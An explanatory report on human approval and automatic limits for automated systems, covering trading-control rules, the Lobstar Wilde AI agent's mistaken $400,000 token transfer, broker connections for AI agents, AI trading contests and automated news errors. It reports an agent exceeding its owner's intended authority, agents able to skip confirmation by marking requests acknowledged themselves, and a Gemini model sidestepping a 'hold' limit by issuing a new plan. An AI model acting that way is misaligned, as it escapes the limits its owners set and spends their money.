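The Prudential Regulation Authority's findings covered four years of weak controls as well as the single order. It found that traders had made about 985 changes to a value limit in a system for quoting prices to clients, 31 of them increases, without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. A hard block offers little protection if traders can raise the limit themselves. The regulator also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. No test had followed an order from one system to the next after a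 trader overrode a soft block, as happened on 2 May.

The authority's rules are short and general. Rule 2.1 requires a firm to have appropriate trading limits and to prevent its systems from sending mistaken orders or contributing to a disorderly market. Rule 2.2(2) requires the firm to test and monitor those systems properly. The FCA enforces a similar rule.

More detailed requirements come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and from RTS 6, a set of technical standards under it for firms that use trading algorithms. The FCA also holds British firms to RTS 6. The main requirements are:

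- automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends, with a cap on how often a strategy can repeat itself
- a kill switch that can cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders immediately
- real-time monitoring for signs of disorderly trading, and further checks after trades
- testing before deployment, which a senior manager or their delegate must authorise
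- a yearly self-assessment of the firm's algorithms and controls

Like the US Market Access Rule, these standards rely on automatic limits rather than human approval of each order. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), if an algorithm has chosen the timing, price or quantity of an order, it is algorithmic trading even when a trader authorises every order. The firm is therefore not exempt from the controls.

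### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

ESMA's non-binding briefing, published in February 2026, deals directly with the weaknesses at Citigroup. It follows a review of firms' controls that ESMA and national regulators began after the 2022 "flash crash in the Nordics", almost certainly the market fall of 2 May. ESMA says hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended. Traders may not split a large order to get around a hard block.

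For soft blocks, ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to override them, such as re-entering the order's details. It also recommends that monitoring staff see these warnings and get an alert when many appear at once. The second measure would have given Citigroup's monitors a reason to call the trader before any shares were sold, provided somebody was watching.

If PTE had required the trader to re-enter the order's total value in dollars, the trader would have typed $58 million, and PTE could have compared this with its own figure of $196 billion. If it had required the quantity instead, the trader would probably have typed 58 million again and confirmed the mistake.

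In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate automatic limits on orders, and many applied them at the last internal gateway, so an order over the limit could not leave the firm. The firms also introduced new algorithms slowly, in a form of staged release, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely.

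The weaknesses mostly concerned responsibility for the controls. Some firms had not written down who owned a limit, and some compliance staff did not fully understand how the limits worked. Other firms relied on outside suppliers to test the algorithms they had bought. The FCA asked two firms for formal attestations where it wanted to be sure of progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

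The FCA's review does not discuss AI, but ESMA's briefing has a section on it. MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, so ESMA applies their existing duties to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the yearly self-assessment and be able to explain how it affects an algorithm's decisions. The EU's AI Act currently adds little because its list of high-risk uses, which the EU reviews every year, does not include AI-based trading.

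Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA suggests that retraining a machine learning model may be one. But a model can also change through small adjustments, none of which seems large enough to require a new test. ESMA tells firms to manage the risk that these add up to an untested material change. Firms could do so by comparing the current model with the last version a person approved, rather than with the previous day's version.

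## Lobstar Wilde and AI agents that trade on their own, 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52 million units of a cryptocurrency, worth more than $400,000 at the market price. It had meant to send about $300 worth. Knight Capital and Citigroup had automatic limits, but these did not cover the erroneous orders that went through. Lobstar Wilde's owner had given the agent a wallet and let it sign transactions alone, and he mentions no limit on their size in his account of the incident.

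SolanaFloor, a news site about the Solana blockchain, reported in *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* that the owner, Nik Pash, worked at OpenAI and had been head of AI at Cline, a startup that makes a coding agent. Pash explained the technical causes in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which he wrote under the name pashpashpash.

### A gift the agent had no record of

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, software for personal AI agents. For a few weeks he let it read and write but not handle money or talk to anyone else. Then he gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL (Solana's currency), an account on X and access to trading systems. SolanaFloor reports that he wanted it to become a millionaire and told it to make no mistakes.

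Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave its wallet 5 percent of all the tokens. The agent also received a fee whenever anyone traded them. When someone begged for money in its replies, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sent the tokens to that person and posted a mocking comment.

The routine depended on knowing how many tokens were already in the wallet, and the agent lost that information in a crash. OpenClaw keeps an agent's current conversation separate from its long-term notes, files that load at the start of every session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to a file, then summarises the conversation. This time the conversation contained a tool name of more than 200 characters, and the company supplying the language model rejected every request that included it. OpenClaw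 uses the model to write the summary, so it could not make one, and the agent never got the prompt to save its notes.

Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent recovered its personality and its habit of tipping, but not the knowledge that it owned 52 million tokens, which it had never written to a file.

A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, saying that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook its entire balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all. At the market price, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens, so comparing the balance with the price would have exposed the mistake.

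### Was it a decimal error?

Pash's account fits the facts better than the simpler explanation in many reports, that the agent misplaced a decimal point. He does not mention a decimal error. The agent sent its entire balance, and a misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence. The transfer was also nearly 1,500 times the intended amount, while a decimal error multiplies a number by a power of 10. This second point is weaker because the token's price was moving quickly.

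The agent's own explanation doesn't help much, because it posted that it had tried to send a beggar $4, while the request was for 4 SOL. Pash's account also has a weakness because he was reconstructing the failure of his own project, and SolanaFloor notes that some traders suspected a publicity stunt.

The two explanations suggest different fixes. Better number handling would prevent a decimal error but not restore a lost memory. A limit on transfer size would catch either mistake.

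### Paper value and cash

Pash valued the tokens at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, but some other reports put the value as low as $250,000. These are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by a recent price. Nobody could have sold 5 percent of all the tokens at that price, because there were too few buyers.

The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly received around $40,000, or 9 percent of the paper value. That amount is a better estimate than the paper value of what the agent could have raised in a quick sale, although a slower sale might have brought in more. Attention from the incident later pushed the price up, and the same tokens were worth almost $550,000 on paper when SolanaFloor published its report.

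Pash had paid for only the last $300 worth of the tokens. The publicity also increased trading, and the fees helped raise the wallet's value above $300,000 by the end of the weekend. This good luck is not evidence that the arrangement was safe. If the wallet had held $441,000 in an ordinary currency, the same mistake would have lost the full amount.

### Checks that would have stopped the transfer

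The sender of a blockchain transfer normally can't reverse it, so any check had to happen before the transfer. Lobstar Wilde usually sent a few hundred dollars at a time, and later paid people about $500 each for small tasks. The table compares several possible checks, using an invented threshold of $1,000.

| Check | Would it have stopped the transfer? | Cost to an agent that sends small tips all day |
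|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1,000 per transfer | Yes | None for ordinary tips |
| Owner approves transfers above $1,000 | Very likely, if the request showed the true value | Almost none |
| Owner approves every transfer | Probably, if the owner read the request | Every tip waits, including overnight |
| One-hour delay on every transfer | Only if someone looked during that hour | Every tip arrives an hour late |
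| One-hour delay above $1,000, with an alert | Probably, if the owner was awake | None for ordinary tips |
| Balance check before and after each purchase | Yes | One extra step per tip |

A cap on transfer size or an approval threshold would have been the best choice, because the mistaken transfer was hundreds of times larger than any normal one. Requiring approval for every tip would also have stopped it, but would have risked approval fatigue. If the agent had sent 30 tips a day, Pash would have approved 900 harmless requests in a month.

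An approval request also has to show the correct value of the transfer. If the agent had written the request, it would probably have described a $300 tip, because it had valued the tokens at that amount. The wallet software would have to calculate the value independently and refuse the transfer if it could not find a price. At Citigroup, a missing price produced exactly the number the trader expected to see.

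A delay without an alert would have been a poor safeguard. The agent had been inactive for more than six hours before Pash noticed the crash that morning, so an hour could easily have passed unnoticed.

Pash put $50,000 in the wallet, but strangers then added tokens with a much higher paper value, so limiting the initial deposit would not have limited the possible loss. An owner who relies on a small balance to limit losses also has to stop outsiders from adding to it, or move what they send somewhere the agent can't reach.

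A cap on each transfer may not be enough, because an agent that has miscalculated a transfer as $300 may treat a refusal as a technical fault and retry with smaller amounts. A second limit, on the daily total, would keep those retries from adding up to a large loss. A limit of $5,000 a day would still have allowed the agent to send 16 tips of $300.

Insurance could cover part of the losses from transactions that safety checks fail to stop. MetaMask's *Architecture*, which documents a cryptocurrency wallet for agents, describes a guarantee of up to $10,000 on transactions that the wallet's checks mark as safe. Even if a mistaken gift qualified, the maximum payment would be a quarter of what the recipient made from the tokens.

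### How brokers and exchanges connect agents to customers' accounts

Pash built his own setup, but customers of several brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges can now connect an agent to an account in a few minutes. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems operate other companies' software. The most important difference between the products is where confirmation takes place, because an agent can skip the confirmation if it is responsible for asking for it.

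Through the standard connection at Interactive Brokers, a US broker, an AI agent can prepare an instruction, but the customer must review it and submit the order on the broker's own platform. *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) described this at the June launch as a guardrail that set the company apart from rivals testing fully autonomous agents.

Interactive Brokers has since announced an exception. Its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes Autonomous Trading, in which an agent places orders without approval inside a separate "AI Partition" of the account. The customer funds the partition with cash, and the agent can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. To qualify, a customer must approve and carry out at least ten AI-prepared trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The company plans to offer a test as an alternative.

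Ten good trades are weak evidence that an agent is safe, because serious mistakes may be rare. The requirement is probably more useful for teaching customers how the system works.

The connection program from Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, starts with market data and practice trading, and the customer has to choose to add live trading or withdrawals. The program then asks the customer to approve each order, withdrawal or transfer. Some AI apps can't display this question. In those apps, the action goes ahead if the AI model itself marks the request as acknowledged, so Kraken tells customers to rely on the app's own approval prompt. A customer can also turn off Kraken's check with a single setting when starting the program.

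Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, launched a set of tools called Agent OS in August 2026. According to Binance's documentation for its MCP connection, the agent restates every order, cancellation or internal transfer and waits for the customer's approval. The documentation does not explain whether Binance would refuse an order from an agent that failed to ask. tbreak, a technology news site, reports that users can either approve every order or let the agent run autonomously, an option the documentation does not mention.

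Binance requires the agent to trade in a separate sub-account that starts empty. The agent can't send money to an outside address or take more from the main account. Customers can still let it trade futures or use borrowed money, and with either, a small price movement can cause a large loss.

Customers of the US broker Robinhood can remove the confirmation step by telling the agent not to ask. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent with this instruction can place trades without approval, so one sentence from the customer can amount to a standing permission. When Robinhood (2026) launched the product in May, it promised previews of orders "when appropriate" and let customers choose to approve every purchase an agent makes with a credit card.

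Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places the order. The guide does not state that an agent must simulate an order before placing it. Agents can buy shares and sell the ones they own, and more kinds of investment are to follow.

| Product | Confirmation by default | How the customer can remove it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
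| Interactive Brokers | Customer submits each order on the broker's platform | Qualify for Autonomous Trading | Cash in the partition; no borrowing or short selling |
| Kraken | Kraken's program asks, if the AI app can show the question | One setting at startup | No live trading until added; optional size limits |
| Binance | Agent asks before every order, cancellation or transfer | tbreak reports an autonomous mode | Money in the sub-account; no withdrawals |
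| Robinhood | Customer can review orders before the agent acts | Tell the agent not to ask | Money in the agent's account; shares only, no short selling |

These guides describe no control that stops an agent after it has lost a set amount. The nearest substitute is to put little money in the account, as Binance recommends. Kraken lets customers limit position sizes and the currencies an agent may trade, through settings on the key that gives the agent access. The agent can't override these limits unless it can reach the settings page.

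The controls for stopping an agent also differ. Binance's emergency stop disconnects every agent and closes all orders and positions in the sub-account in one step. At Interactive Brokers, a customer can revoke an agent's access, but this does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. A customer who disconnects a faulty agent may therefore still buy more shares minutes later through the orders it left open.

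All four companies warn customers about the risks, and some of the warnings seem inconsistent with the promises of control. Interactive Brokers says that linking an AI provider gives the provider's agents full control of the account "without any controls or limits", but the same page describes the limits of the partition. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says the company does not supervise, monitor or audit customers' agents. But the company's launch statement promised that support staff could look up what a customer had asked an agent to do and what the agent did, which helps with a dispute but happens only after the trade.

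A transfer like Lobstar Wilde's would be impossible through Binance's connection, and Robinhood lists no tool that sends money to another person. Kraken would require approval by default because it treats withdrawals as dangerous. Agents with these restrictions can still lose money by trading.

### Real-money contests between AI models

Alpha Arena, a series of public contests run by the startup Nof1, gives some idea of how well AI models trade without human approval. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season, which ended on 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts have no expiry date. Traders can use them to bet that a price will rise or fall, and can use leverage to take positions larger than the money they put down.

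Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model replied with an action, which the software carried out without human review. To open a position, the model also had to specify the position's size and leverage, a confidence score and an exit plan.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances posted by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The percentages are calculated from those balances.

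| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |
| All six | $42,298 | −30% |

The published results do not match exactly. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts the loss of OpenAI's model at 63 percent.

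Nof1 then ran "Season 1.5", in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four competitions. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four competitions, according to a post by Azhang reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. If both counts are right, the other seven models profited in only 2 of their 28 attempts.

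These contests are too small to rank the models. Nof1 acknowledges the short period and the lack of statistical rigour, and says early successes may be luck. Newer models have also replaced the ones that took part. Azhang told Business Standard that language models can't make money by themselves and need sophisticated software around them. He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because his company is building a system for people who want to create trading agents.

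### Bad orders and bad bets

An approval step would have been practical in Alpha Arena, where the models made decisions every few minutes rather than thousands of times a second. But it would have prevented only some of the losses.

Human approval would have been most useful for catching mistakes that a person could check. In trials before the first season, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite explicit notes. A model could mistake a falling price for a rising one. A reviewer with a price chart could have noticed that the model's stated reason for a trade was false. Nof1 fixed the problem more simply by reversing the list.

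Another model, a smaller version of Qwen, planned to take its profit after a rise of 0.5 percent but wrote down a price only 0.3 percent higher. A reviewer or a few lines of code could have caught this by checking the arithmetic.

Excessive trading is harder to see when reviewing one order at a time. In the early trials, the models took many profits that were smaller than the fees, and trading costs dominated their results. Each of those trades might have looked reasonable to a reviewer. In one competition of Season 1.5, Qwen made 1,418 trades in two weeks, or about 100 a day, while Grok 4.20 made 158 with the same instructions. A daily limit on trades or fees would work better for this problem than approval, just as a limit on the total would have worked better for Knight's.

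Nof1 reduced the fees by telling the models to take fewer, larger positions and by introducing leverage. This made each decision more important and would have strengthened the case for reviewing it.

One trade that Nof1 describes in full shows how hard such a review can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an account worth $10,259 and already held a leveraged position in another currency. It proposed to buy about $67,000 of bitcoin, which would bring its total exposure to almost eight times the value of the account. It planned to sell if the price fell about 1.5 percent, at a loss of roughly $1,000. The price rose and the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, though a cautious reviewer could reasonably have rejected it as too risky.

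The reviewer would not have been wrong, because a risky bet can pay off. Still, the example shows that approving such a trade is an investment decision. The reviewer can confirm that the order matches the model's plan and stays within agreed limits, but not that bitcoin will rise in the next 16 hours. A customer who could predict that would have little need for the agent. Most of the contest's losses probably came from poor trades in this sense, although Nof1 has not published a breakdown.

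A badly written automatic limit can fail too. In one trial, Nof1 barred a Gemini model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The restriction appeared in the model's reasoning, and the model complied with it by issuing a new trading plan, which counted as a different action, before going back to holding.

### FINRA's warning

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, addressed AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). When it announced the report, FINRA named "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval" as a risk. It also warned that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that complicated chains of steps can be hard to trace afterwards.

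The words "actual or intended" matter in a case like Lobstar Wilde's. Pash had given the agent the means to send every token in its wallet and set no limit, so it had the actual authority to do so and exceeded only the authority he intended. Software can enforce an intention only after someone has turned it into a rule, such as a maximum transfer.

The warning does not create a new rule. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a follow-up based on conversations with brokers, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert says that his observations also create no new requirements and that existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology. He lists agents that carry out trades among the types firms are beginning to explore, and says further discussions will inform future guidance. By contrast, the law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025)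 that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records shift materially once an AI system can act rather than only produce text.

Both discussions mainly concern agents that brokers use themselves. In products for ordinary investors, the customer chooses an agent made by another company, and the broker carries out the agent's orders. Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* points out that the legal category of these products is unclear. A service that only executes a customer's instructions has lighter duties than one that gives investment advice, and an agent that finds a trade, judges the risk and opens the position may not fit the lighter category.

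Like FINRA, the European regulator ESMA relies on existing rules in its February 2026 briefing. In the United States, the automatic checks under the Market Access Rule also cover orders that an agent places. These checks should stop an agent from repeating Citigroup's error on a customer's behalf, but they would not stop it from putting the customer's last $5,000 into the wrong company, because an order of that size looks normal to the broker.

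## News text published without an editor at Microsoft and Apple

A trading firm can cap the size of an order, but a publisher has no equivalent limit because a false headline looks much like a true one. Publishers that automate their text therefore have to rely on editors, or on software too narrow to make many mistakes. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, chose narrow software in 2014. Microsoft and Apple later put more flexible software between news organisations and their readers, with much worse results.

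### Earnings reports at the Associated Press

In July 2014 AP began using Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, to write stories about companies' quarterly results. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, analysts at Zacks Investment Research collected figures from company filings, press releases and share prices. Wordsmith then put the figures into wording that AP journalists had approved, following rules they had helped to write. For example, the journalists had to define in numbers how far profits could differ from forecasts before the gap counted as large.

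A later story about Netflix, reproduced by Quartz, shows how simple these reports are. Netflix had earned $2.11 a share, below the average forecast of $2.20 from 13 analysts surveyed by Zacks, so the program used the sentence for results that fall short of expectations. Lisa Gibbs, who led AP's work on automation, told Depp that such stories contain "zero artificial intelligence" because the software learns nothing (*AI Promising More, Better Reporting From AP*).

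AP's managing editor, Lou Ferrara, told Beaujon in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived* that people had checked all the early stories and that some had contained bugs. Staff logged the errors and sent them to Automated Insights, which adjusted the program. In October 2014 AP began publishing stories "without human intervention", according to a report by The Verge reproduced in Friendly Letter's *Robots Writing News Stories??*. People had checked every story for about three months, roughly one round of quarterly results.

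AP kept people involved in the stories where most readers would notice a mistake. In 2015 its staff always added their own reporting to stories on 80 companies, and editors reviewed those on another 220. AP was producing about 3,500 stories a quarter by then, up from about 300 before automation, so roughly 3,200 were probably published without anyone at AP reading them first. IR Impact's *How automated financial news is changing quarterly earnings coverage* (2018) gives a total of 4,700 for the first quarter of 2018, although Gibbs put it at about 3,700 that year.

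AP says its automated earnings stories contained fewer errors than stories written by hand. Philana Patterson, the editor overseeing the project, said in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an interview on AP's own site, that almost all the remaining errors came from numbers someone had entered wrongly. She later told Nieman Reports that AP had traced only two published errors to the program itself. At more than 3,000 stories a quarter, that is about 2 in 10,000. The figure excludes errors in the data and any mistakes nobody noticed, and Patterson declined to give an overall error rate.

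The low number is still believable, because AP tightly limited what the program could write. AP left out harder material, such as the reasons for a change in profits, to keep the stories accurate. When an editor found a mistake during testing, the developers could fix the rule that caused it, which prevented the same mistake in later stories. AP had moved most of the human checking from the stories to the templates, much as a trading firm can check its software before deployment instead of checking each order. According to Nieman Lab, journalists then maintained the templates and watched for errors in published stories.

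Having an editor read every article does not necessarily lead to fewer errors. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a list of newsroom mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, describes a test at the technology site CNET. Starting in November 2022, CNET published 77 short personal finance explainers drafted with an AI tool. Editors wrote the outlines and edited the drafts, but after an audit CNET issued corrections on 41 of the 77 (53 percent). Some of the mistakes were small, such as incomplete company names. The AI tool could write almost anything, so CNET's editors had to check every sentence, whereas AP's editors only had to check a limited set of rules.

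### When the data is wrong

AP's method depended on correct data. In July 2015, AP reported in a story on Netflix's results that the shares had fallen 71 percent since the start of the year, as Business Insider's *Humans* pointed out. The shares had actually more or less doubled, but Netflix had just split each one into seven, and the data did not reflect the split. A doubled price divided by seven is 29 percent of the original, which looks like a 71 percent fall.

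The split also led AP to report wrongly in its headline that Netflix had missed forecasts. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, the story compared the post-split profit of 6 cents a share with a pre-split forecast of 32 cents. Adjusted for the split, the forecast was between 4 and 5 cents, so Netflix had beaten it.

Wordsmith had no rule for holding back a story with an extreme number. AP could have sent an editor every story in which a share price had fallen by more than half. This story would have been among them, and reading those few would have taken far less work than reviewing 3,500.

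The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem on 21 June 2017. Its program Quakebot turns earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey into short news reports. At 4:52 that afternoon, the newspaper reported on its website and on Twitter that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake had struck near Santa Barbara. The agency had sent its alert one minute earlier, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017). The earthquake had actually happened in 1925. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology had been correcting its location in the agency's records when a software error changed the year to 2025 and sent out the alert.

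Quakebot worked as its programmer intended, but a date check would have stopped the report, because 2025 was still eight years away. The date kept most other newsrooms from acting on the alert, according to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*. Quakebot could also have compared the e-mail with the agency's website, where the earthquake never appeared, as CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* noted. The newspaper had reason to expect bad alerts, because Slate (2014) had reported three years earlier, citing Quakebot's creator, that the program sometimes wrote up false ones.

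It is unclear whether an editor saw the report before it was published. The Anchorage Daily News describes it as automatic, and the Los Angeles Times called the tweet "automated". But a Los Angeles Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication. If an editor reviewed this one, they took about a minute at most and did not notice the date.

The agency told iMediaEthics that it had added human confirmation to prevent a repeat, but this evidently did not stop every false alert. In March 2026 its system again produced false earthquake alerts, which it quickly withdrew. The Sacramento Bee's owner runs a bot that writes up the agency's alerts, and the newspaper's website published several reports of earthquakes that had not happened, according to SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026).

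### Microsoft's news portal after 2020

Microsoft's portal MSN mostly republishes other outlets' articles and pays for them, according to IOL's *Microsoft jettisons MSN jobs moving further away from human editors*. Human editors chose the articles, edited them and matched them with pictures. Microsoft said in 2018 that more than 800 editors did this work in 50 locations, according to Inter Press Service's *Microsoft lays off journalists to replace them with AI* (2020). By 2020, software was scanning and filtering articles and suggesting photos to the editors.

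In May 2020 about 50 contract workers in the United States and 27 in Britain learned that they would lose their jobs, while Microsoft's full-time staff kept theirs, according to Engadget's *Microsoft cuts dozens of staff as it shifts to AI for*. Microsoft's statement to TechNewsWorld did not mention AI, but the British workers heard that software would replace them, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft sacks journalists to replace them with robots*. ITPro's *Microsoft to replace journalists with AI* quotes an American contractor as saying the work had been "semi-automated for a few months". A British colleague warned that the change was risky because human editors followed very strict guidelines, K24 TV reported.

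Within weeks, MSN mistakenly illustrated an article about the singer Jade Thirlwall, who is mixed race, with a picture of another mixed-race member of her band. Thirlwall complained on Instagram that MSN could not tell apart the two women of colour in a group of four, IOL reported. The Guardian reported that MSN's remaining staff could not stop the software from selecting a story, so their managers told them to watch for the Guardian's own article about the mistake and delete it if the software published it. These editors were on the loop and could act only after an article was public.

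Three errors in 2023 drew much wider attention. In August, a travel guide on Microsoft's site recommended the Ottawa Food Bank, a charity for people who cannot afford food, as a tourist attraction and suggested that visitors consider going "on an empty stomach". Microsoft removed the guide and blamed human error. It said the text came from "algorithmic techniques with human review", not from a large language model or an unsupervised AI.

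If the statement is accurate, the guide had an approval step, and the reviewer approved it with a food bank listed as a tourist attraction. Microsoft did not explain what the reviewer was supposed to check or how many guides one person handled. Anyone who read the entry carefully would have noticed the problem, so the reviewer most likely skimmed it or never reached it.

In September MSN published an obituary of Brandon Hunter, a former basketball player who died at 42. The headline called him "useless at 42". The article came from a little-known partner site and looked like another outlet's report in which a program had replaced words with supposed synonyms. "Passed away" had become "handed away", and Hunter's games had become "video games". Microsoft removed the article and said it was improving its systems for catching inaccurate material from partners.

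The third error was a poll placed beside an accurate article. In October the Guardian reported the death of a young woman at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software generated a poll asking readers to guess whether the cause was murder, accident or suicide, and placed it beside the report. Some readers assumed that the Guardian had written the poll, and one demanded that the newspaper sack the journalist. Anna Bateson, chief executive of the Guardian's parent company, complained to Microsoft's president and asked that Microsoft not use experimental AI beside Guardian journalism without the newspaper's approval. Microsoft switched off its generated polls on all news articles.

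| Error in 2023 | What was automated | What Microsoft said about checks |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank listed as a tourist sight | Writing the guide, at least in part | A person had reviewed the text |
| Insulting obituary | Probably the partner's rewriting and MSN's selection of the article | Systems for catching partners' errors would improve |
| Poll beside a report of a death | Writing the poll and placing it | The poll should not have appeared, and all such polls would stop |

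The three Microsoft cases needed different fixes, and more editors would not always have been the best one. For the obituary, Microsoft needed stricter control over which partners could publish on MSN, since one decision about an unreliable site covers everything it sends. For the polls, Microsoft could have blocked them on every article about a death, or let each publisher decide once whether to allow them, as Bateson asked. The food bank is the only case where Microsoft mainly needed its reviewer to read the text.

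### Apple's notification summaries

A journalist normally writes each BBC news alert, and someone checks it before it is sent to the app. In late 2024, Apple began using a language model on its newer iPhones to condense several waiting alerts from one app into a line or two, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The phone showed the result under the app's name and logo, with only a small symbol to mark it as a summary.

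In December 2024, days after Apple launched its notification summaries in Britain, the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive and in custody. The rest of the summary was accurate, which probably made the false part more convincing. An earlier summary of New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In January, another summary under the BBC's name described Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final.

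No editor could have caught these mistakes, because the iPhone produced each summary after the BBC had sent its alerts. The wording depended on which alerts the owner had not yet opened, so two readers could see different summaries of the same day's news. The BBC received no copies of the summaries and could learn of an error only when a reader reported it or posted a screenshot.

Having a person approve each summary would have been as impractical as having one approve each of Knight Capital's orders, but an earlier check was possible. Apple could have asked news organisations to write a short version of each alert, which their editors would have approved along with the long one, or let publishers exclude their apps. At the time, only the phone's owner could turn the summaries off.

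Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, asked Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple at first promised only to make it clearer which text was a summary. In mid-January 2025, it suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of its next software update. It began showing summaries for other apps in italics.

Apple restored news summaries in iOS 26, released in September 2025, but users have to turn them on. Apple warns them that a summary may change the meaning of the original headline and that they should verify the information. This is more honest than the first version, but it leaves the checking to readers. They can verify a summary only by reading the original alert or opening the article, which the feature is meant to save them from doing.

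### Platform headlines and answers since 2025

Google has since taken a similar step with headlines. In December 2025 The Verge reported that Discover, the feed of articles in Google's phone app, was showing some users short AI-written headlines in place of the publishers' own. According to one, the price of the Steam Machine, a forthcoming games console, had been revealed, but the article underneath, from the technology site Ars Technica, gave no price. Google first called this a small experiment, but by January 2026 it was describing the headlines as a feature that users liked. Unlike Apple's summaries, a headline for a single article could go to the publisher for approval before anyone saw it, though this would cause some delay.

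AI systems also answer questions about developing news, when reliable reports are scarce. After the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the chatbot Grok, the search engine Perplexity and Google's AI summaries gave users false information, according to CBS News' *AI fuels false claims after Charlie Kirk's death, analysis reveals*. An editor can wait until the facts are clearer, but a system that has to answer every question immediately would need a rule for declining to answer or showing only links until then.

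Examples like these attract attention because they are bad, so they don't show how often such systems are wrong. Apple has not published an error rate for its summaries. In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a large international study of AI answers to questions about the news.

In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated about 2,700 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

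| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Significant problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution | 31% |
| Significant problem with accuracy, including outdated facts | 20% |

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants had such problems in 30 to 37 percent of theirs.

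The 20 percent figure for accuracy is closer to what most people mean by an error rate than the 45 percent figure, which includes answers that were not false. Both figures rest on the judgement of individual journalists, whose employers have an interest in the result because AI answers compete with their news services. The assistants now run on newer models, which may do better. The BBC had already seen some improvement since its smaller study in December 2024, in which 51 percent of answers had significant problems.

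These numbers also can't be compared directly with AP's two errors in roughly 10,000 stories. AP counted only published mistakes it had traced to its program, while the broadcasters looked for every kind of flaw. But even if AP had missed 99 of every 100 errors, its rate would have been about 2 percent, a tenth of the assistants' rate of accuracy problems. The gap probably comes more from the task than from the software's age. A template for earnings reports covers the same few questions every quarter, while an assistant must find its own sources and write a new answer each time.

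### Corrections and who bears the damage

A publisher can correct its own website in minutes. The Los Angeles Times marked its earthquake report as wrong at 4:55, three minutes after publishing it, and deleted the tweet. But it could not ensure that everyone who had seen the tweet also saw the correction. The agency e-mailed its own correction about an hour after the alert.

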